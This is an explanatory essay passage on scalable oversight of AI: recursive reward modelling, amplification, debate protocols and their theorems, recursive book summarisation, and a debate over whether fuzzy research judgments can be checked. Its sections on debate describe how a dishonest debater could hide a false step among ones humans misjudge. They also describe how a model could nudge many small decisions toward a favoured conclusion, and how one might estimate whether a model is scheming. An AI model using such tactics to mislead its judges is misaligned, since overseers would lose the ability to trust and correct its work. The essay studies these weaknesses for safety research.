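Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train assistants to answer smaller questions about a code change, such as whether it handles refunds correctly. People can judge those answers, so ordinary human feedback is enough to train the assistants. A person then uses the assistants' answers to score the whole change, and developers use the scores to train the model that writes the code. If a smaller question is still too hard to judge, developers train further assistants for its parts.

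Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person splits a question into parts, gives them to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should judge better than the model alone, so developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. They then repeat the process with the improved model, whose copies can handle larger parts.

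Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person looks only at the point where the models disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. A reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces through the function to defend it. The reviewing model then disputes one step of the trace, which calls a library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

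All three methods still require a judgment of each output, but the person has to examine less of it. If the methods work, the effort *J* that a judgment takes could stay low as tasks get longer.

### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI tried an early form of this on whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cuts a book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13 at the first level, and the model summarises each group. This continues until one summary covers the whole book. For books of hundreds of thousands of words, the tree has three levels below the final summary.

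People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels of the tree. Someone comparing two summaries of a long section read the shorter summaries beneath them in the tree instead of the section itself. If people had needed to read whole books, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

The finished summaries were sensible and contained important events, but only about 5% of books got one as good as a human's. The model often left out important details or missed the broader context. The best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covers his childhood, marriage and early career. The best one from the fully trained model begins with his election as president and omits all of that. In a summary from a version trained only to imitate human examples, Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, with no explanation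 of who she is.

If the model drops a detail from a passage's summary, the detail cannot return at a higher level, because the model writes the higher summaries from the lower ones, without the passage. In a hypothetical case where each of four rounds of summarising kept 90% of the important points, the final summary would contain about 66% of them. A person who sees only the lower summaries cannot notice the loss. An invented fact is much easier to catch, since anyone can trace it down the tree of summaries to the passage it supposedly came from.

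Errors also affect the inputs to later summaries. As the model changes during training, it writes different summaries at the lowest level, so the inputs at higher levels differ from those it trained on. Wu and colleagues say this effect is stronger higher in the tree, though they did not measure it systematically. Extra training on the lowest level generally improved the ratings one level up. But training rewarded each summary only for its own quality, so the model got no extra credit for keeping a small clue in chapter 2 that explains the ending.

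Books are also unusually easy to divide, because a program can split them by length and each subtask is another summary. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how far natural tasks can be divided this way.

### Halving the disagreement

Debate has a much stronger theoretical case. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts. Alice says what the running total was after the first 512. If her final total is wrong, she must have made a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. She then gives the running total halfway through that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds, one receipt is left, and it is the only one the judge needs to check. Alice claims that it raised the total by $72, from $18,240 to $18,312, but the receipt is for $27.

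A billion receipts would take 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one receipt. The reader in the earlier illustration, who assesses 99% of steps correctly, has about a 0.003% chance of assessing 1,024 steps without a mistake. If debaters reduce the dispute to one step of average difficulty, the reader has a 99% chance of reaching the correct verdict.

The running total is a single number, so the judge can easily read all ten of Alice's midpoint claims. For a software project, each midpoint claim would have to describe every file at that point. Alice can avoid this by writing out the whole computation and having Bob point to the step he disputes. The judge then reads only that step and the few earlier entries it depends on.

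In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read under this second method. They model the computation as a circuit of *s* simple logic gates and show that the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. With 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits: ten to identify the gate Bob disputes, one for Alice's claimed output and two for the gate's inputs. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and a bit in a circuit is much simpler than a human judgment about a research report.

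### The theorem and its assumptions

The original analysis of debate also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove results for an honest debater with realistic limits, even against an opponent with none. They consider any yes-or-no question that a computation can settle in *T* steps using *S* units of memory, consulting human judgment along the way. Each question to a human has length *l*. They prove that debates exist with these costs:

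| Type of debate | Work for each honest debater | Work for the judge | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the disputed part | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Writing out every step and disputing one | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| The same idea, when human answers vary | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

O(1) means that the number stays below a fixed limit no matter how large *T* gets. In the first two types, the judge needs at most one human judgment, and the honest debater always wins. The debaters do slightly more work than the computation takes.

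The third type of debate is more realistic, because people asked the same question often give different answers. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

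*K* measures how sensitive the result is to such estimates. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result must shift by less than *K*δ. If *K* stays constant as the task grows, the number of human judgments also stays constant. But *K* can grow as fast as *T*, and the number of human judgments then grows with *T*², which is more than asking about every step would require. The method saves human judgments only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

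A constant number of judgments can also be very large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol would require people to judge the disputed step roughly 20 million times, because it has to detect differences in probability of about 1 in 600. A different proof could probably require fewer judgments. The honest side wins only 60% of these debates, although repeating a debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%.

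The theorem assumes that people could verify the whole argument by reading it carefully enough. Debate therefore reduces how much they have to read, but it cannot help with an argument they couldn't settle by reading all of it. Both debaters must also accurately predict how people would judge any step. In practice, Bob may have to repeat parts of Alice's work to find her mistake. This could be difficult for agents, since Shen and colleagues could not reproduce every coding run exactly.

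Most importantly, the theorem treats human judgment of each step as the definition of correct. If people consistently misjudge 1% of steps, a dishonest Alice can put her one false claim among them. Bob will point to it, but the judge will side with Alice. The 99% chance of a correct verdict applies to steps of average difficulty, and Alice has an incentive to choose one that people misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to judges who answer some questions incorrectly.

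### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it. Their example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

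Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he would have to find a factor to show which one. If he disputes the wrong range, the rest of the debate concerns a true claim and Alice wins.

This problem had already appeared in experiments with debate. The students who read failed runs for LongRCA Bench faced a milder version of Bob's difficulty. They knew each run had failed but often disagreed about which step was decisive.

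In doubly-efficient debate, Alice cannot use this trick, because she has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. For the 50,000-line code change, she would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. The person reads almost none of this explanation, but a model still has to produce it for each attempt.

### Betting on where the mistake is

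In prover-estimator debate, Alice answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims. Bob no longer has to find the flaw and instead estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. Alice is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and larger errors bring her larger rewards.

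Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way at the next level, his error falls to about one point. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

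The guarantee depends on a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. By contrast, an argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

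For an argument with *d* levels, an honest Alice earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). A dishonest Alice earns on average at most that amount multiplied by her chance of answering correctly, plus an error η that Bob can reduce by doing more work. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest minimum is 1/4,096. Bob has to make η smaller than that to tell the two cases apart, and his work grows with 1/η². His work also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor exceeds a billion. These estimates of Bob's work are upper limits from a proof, and trained models might do well with far less computing.

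The method saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than *q*. This favours questions that people settle by weighing many pieces of evidence, where one bad piece changes little. A long chain of steps that must all be right has a ρ as large as *q*, so the guarantee offers little or no saving. The halving method works well on such chains, though, if Bob can find the mistake.

Some correct arguments are too delicate to pass. If Bob assigns low probabilities to many subclaims, he can defeat a true conclusion that depends on all of them. The protocol rejects such arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones, so it avoids false positives at the cost of more false negatives. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error. Three of the paper's later co-authors found it and corrected the definition of stability in the July 2026 revision.)

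Debate also needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that developers may not be able to arrange this. They show that a judge can rely on a single untrusted model and random checks if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, for example, 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a wrong one, whether the model used a thousand answers or a million.

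They also cite a proof that no method with a single model can work efficiently for every computation. When a result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest making results less sensitive to a wrong answer by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random errors but not misconceptions that people share.

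### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing a judgment may leave its hardest parts unresolved. Their main example is an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely a new AI model is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Part of the assessment might be to decide how relevant a particular experiment is to the new model. Experts may disagree even about this smaller question, and a wrong answer can invalidate everything that relies on the experiment.

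They think dividing a judgment still helps as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true for alignment research.

Even accurate answers can be hard to combine. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, then reads ten papers, each with a result they consider three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls below 0.002%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and after reading them there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If the theory is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the estimate returns to 50%. The overall chance of scheming is therefore about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than if the papers were independent, even though the uncertainty stated in each paper may have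 been correct.

A judge who assesses the papers one at a time will miss this problem. The fault lies in how the parts fit together, as it did when the migration checkpoints all passed but some orders belonged to deleted customers. The shared assumption may be especially hard to notice in AI-generated research, because the same model or closely related ones may have written all ten papers. A judge could ask an agent to select the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

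Halving the receipts avoids this problem because the parts combine by simple logic. If every step is correct, so is the total. Prover-estimator debate goes further by letting Bob give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he can account for one assumption undermining several of them. But these combinations are also why his work grows so quickly with *q*, and ten papers are already a lot for the method to handle at once. Bob also has to know or suspect that the papers share the assumption.

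### Small decisions throughout a long task

The theory is much further developed than the experimental evidence. Most empirical studies of debate use language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe earlier results on standard datasets only as positive signs. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight, the general name for methods like these, for hard fuzzy tasks, but did not make much progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve. The report is brief and has no published figures, and the lack of progress may reflect the available test tasks more than the methods.

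Leike doesn't think this has to prevent AI models from doing alignment research. Several areas of the field already have measurable goals, and he thinks carefully refined rubrics could cover others. Models could also try many ideas, including poor ones, then filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones. He says decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Humans could still read and understand the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are.

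Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper with Bowkis, disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that fuzzy judgment is spread throughout research, so no one can isolate it and check it separately. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small decisions about how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. Even long tasks that look crisp contain too many such decisions for anyone to check them all. He also pointed out that human scientists correct their mistakes partly because different groups make different ones, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

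Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them correct for such errors. He accepted that there are many small judgment calls but said most of them arguably don't matter much. He also called better performance on fuzzy tasks one of the weakest points in the plan to automate alignment research.

Leike may be right that most small decisions don't matter, but a judge still has to know which ones do. The students in Qi and colleagues' study agreed poorly about which mistakes had lasting effects, even in fairly short runs. It would presumably be harder to tell which choices of graph or emphasis mattered in a month of research.

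Pfau's objection is most serious where the debate theorem's *K* is large, and Leike's reply amounts to a claim that *K* is small for most research. Suppose a project contains 1,000 small decisions, and a model shifts the probability of each by a tenth of a percentage point towards a favourable conclusion. If the result depends on only a few of the decisions and *K* is 5, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than half a percentage point. If the effects add up fully, *K* is 1,000 and the shift could reverse the conclusion. In that case, Bob can't point to a decisive mistake, because each decision looks reasonable by itself. Nobody has measured *K* for real research projects.

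### Choosing the parts after seeing the work

A checkpoint writer has to foresee the stages of a task and the faults that might occur between them, while a debater can examine the work after it is finished. In the shop migration, Bob could find an order in the new database that belongs to a deleted customer and show it to the judge, even if nobody had thought of that fault beforehand. If the agent had added a stage to correct the time zones, Alice could explain why, and the judge could accept it without anyone having to revise a checker.

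This makes division more useful for judgment than for specification when a task is open-ended, because the judge only has to consider the design that the agent chose. However, checkpoints only have to be planned once, while every debate needs a model that can find the attempt's fault and a person or trustworthy substitute to answer the final question. If answering takes ten minutes, 320 attempts at a 500-hour project would need about 53 hours of human time, compared with 8,000 hours if each verdict took 5% as long as the task. The lower figure assumes that the debaters always find the right question.

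Wu and colleagues' book summaries fall between the two approaches. People judged text the model had already written, but a program had divided the book by length before anyone knew what mattered in the story. A debater could instead go straight to the chapter that a summary misrepresents.

Developers can also turn some of a judge's findings into tests. Once Bob has found an order attached to a deleted customer, a developer can write a test that looks for such orders in every later attempt. No similar test will detect a doubtful assumption shared by ten research papers, so a judge would have to look for one again in each new set.
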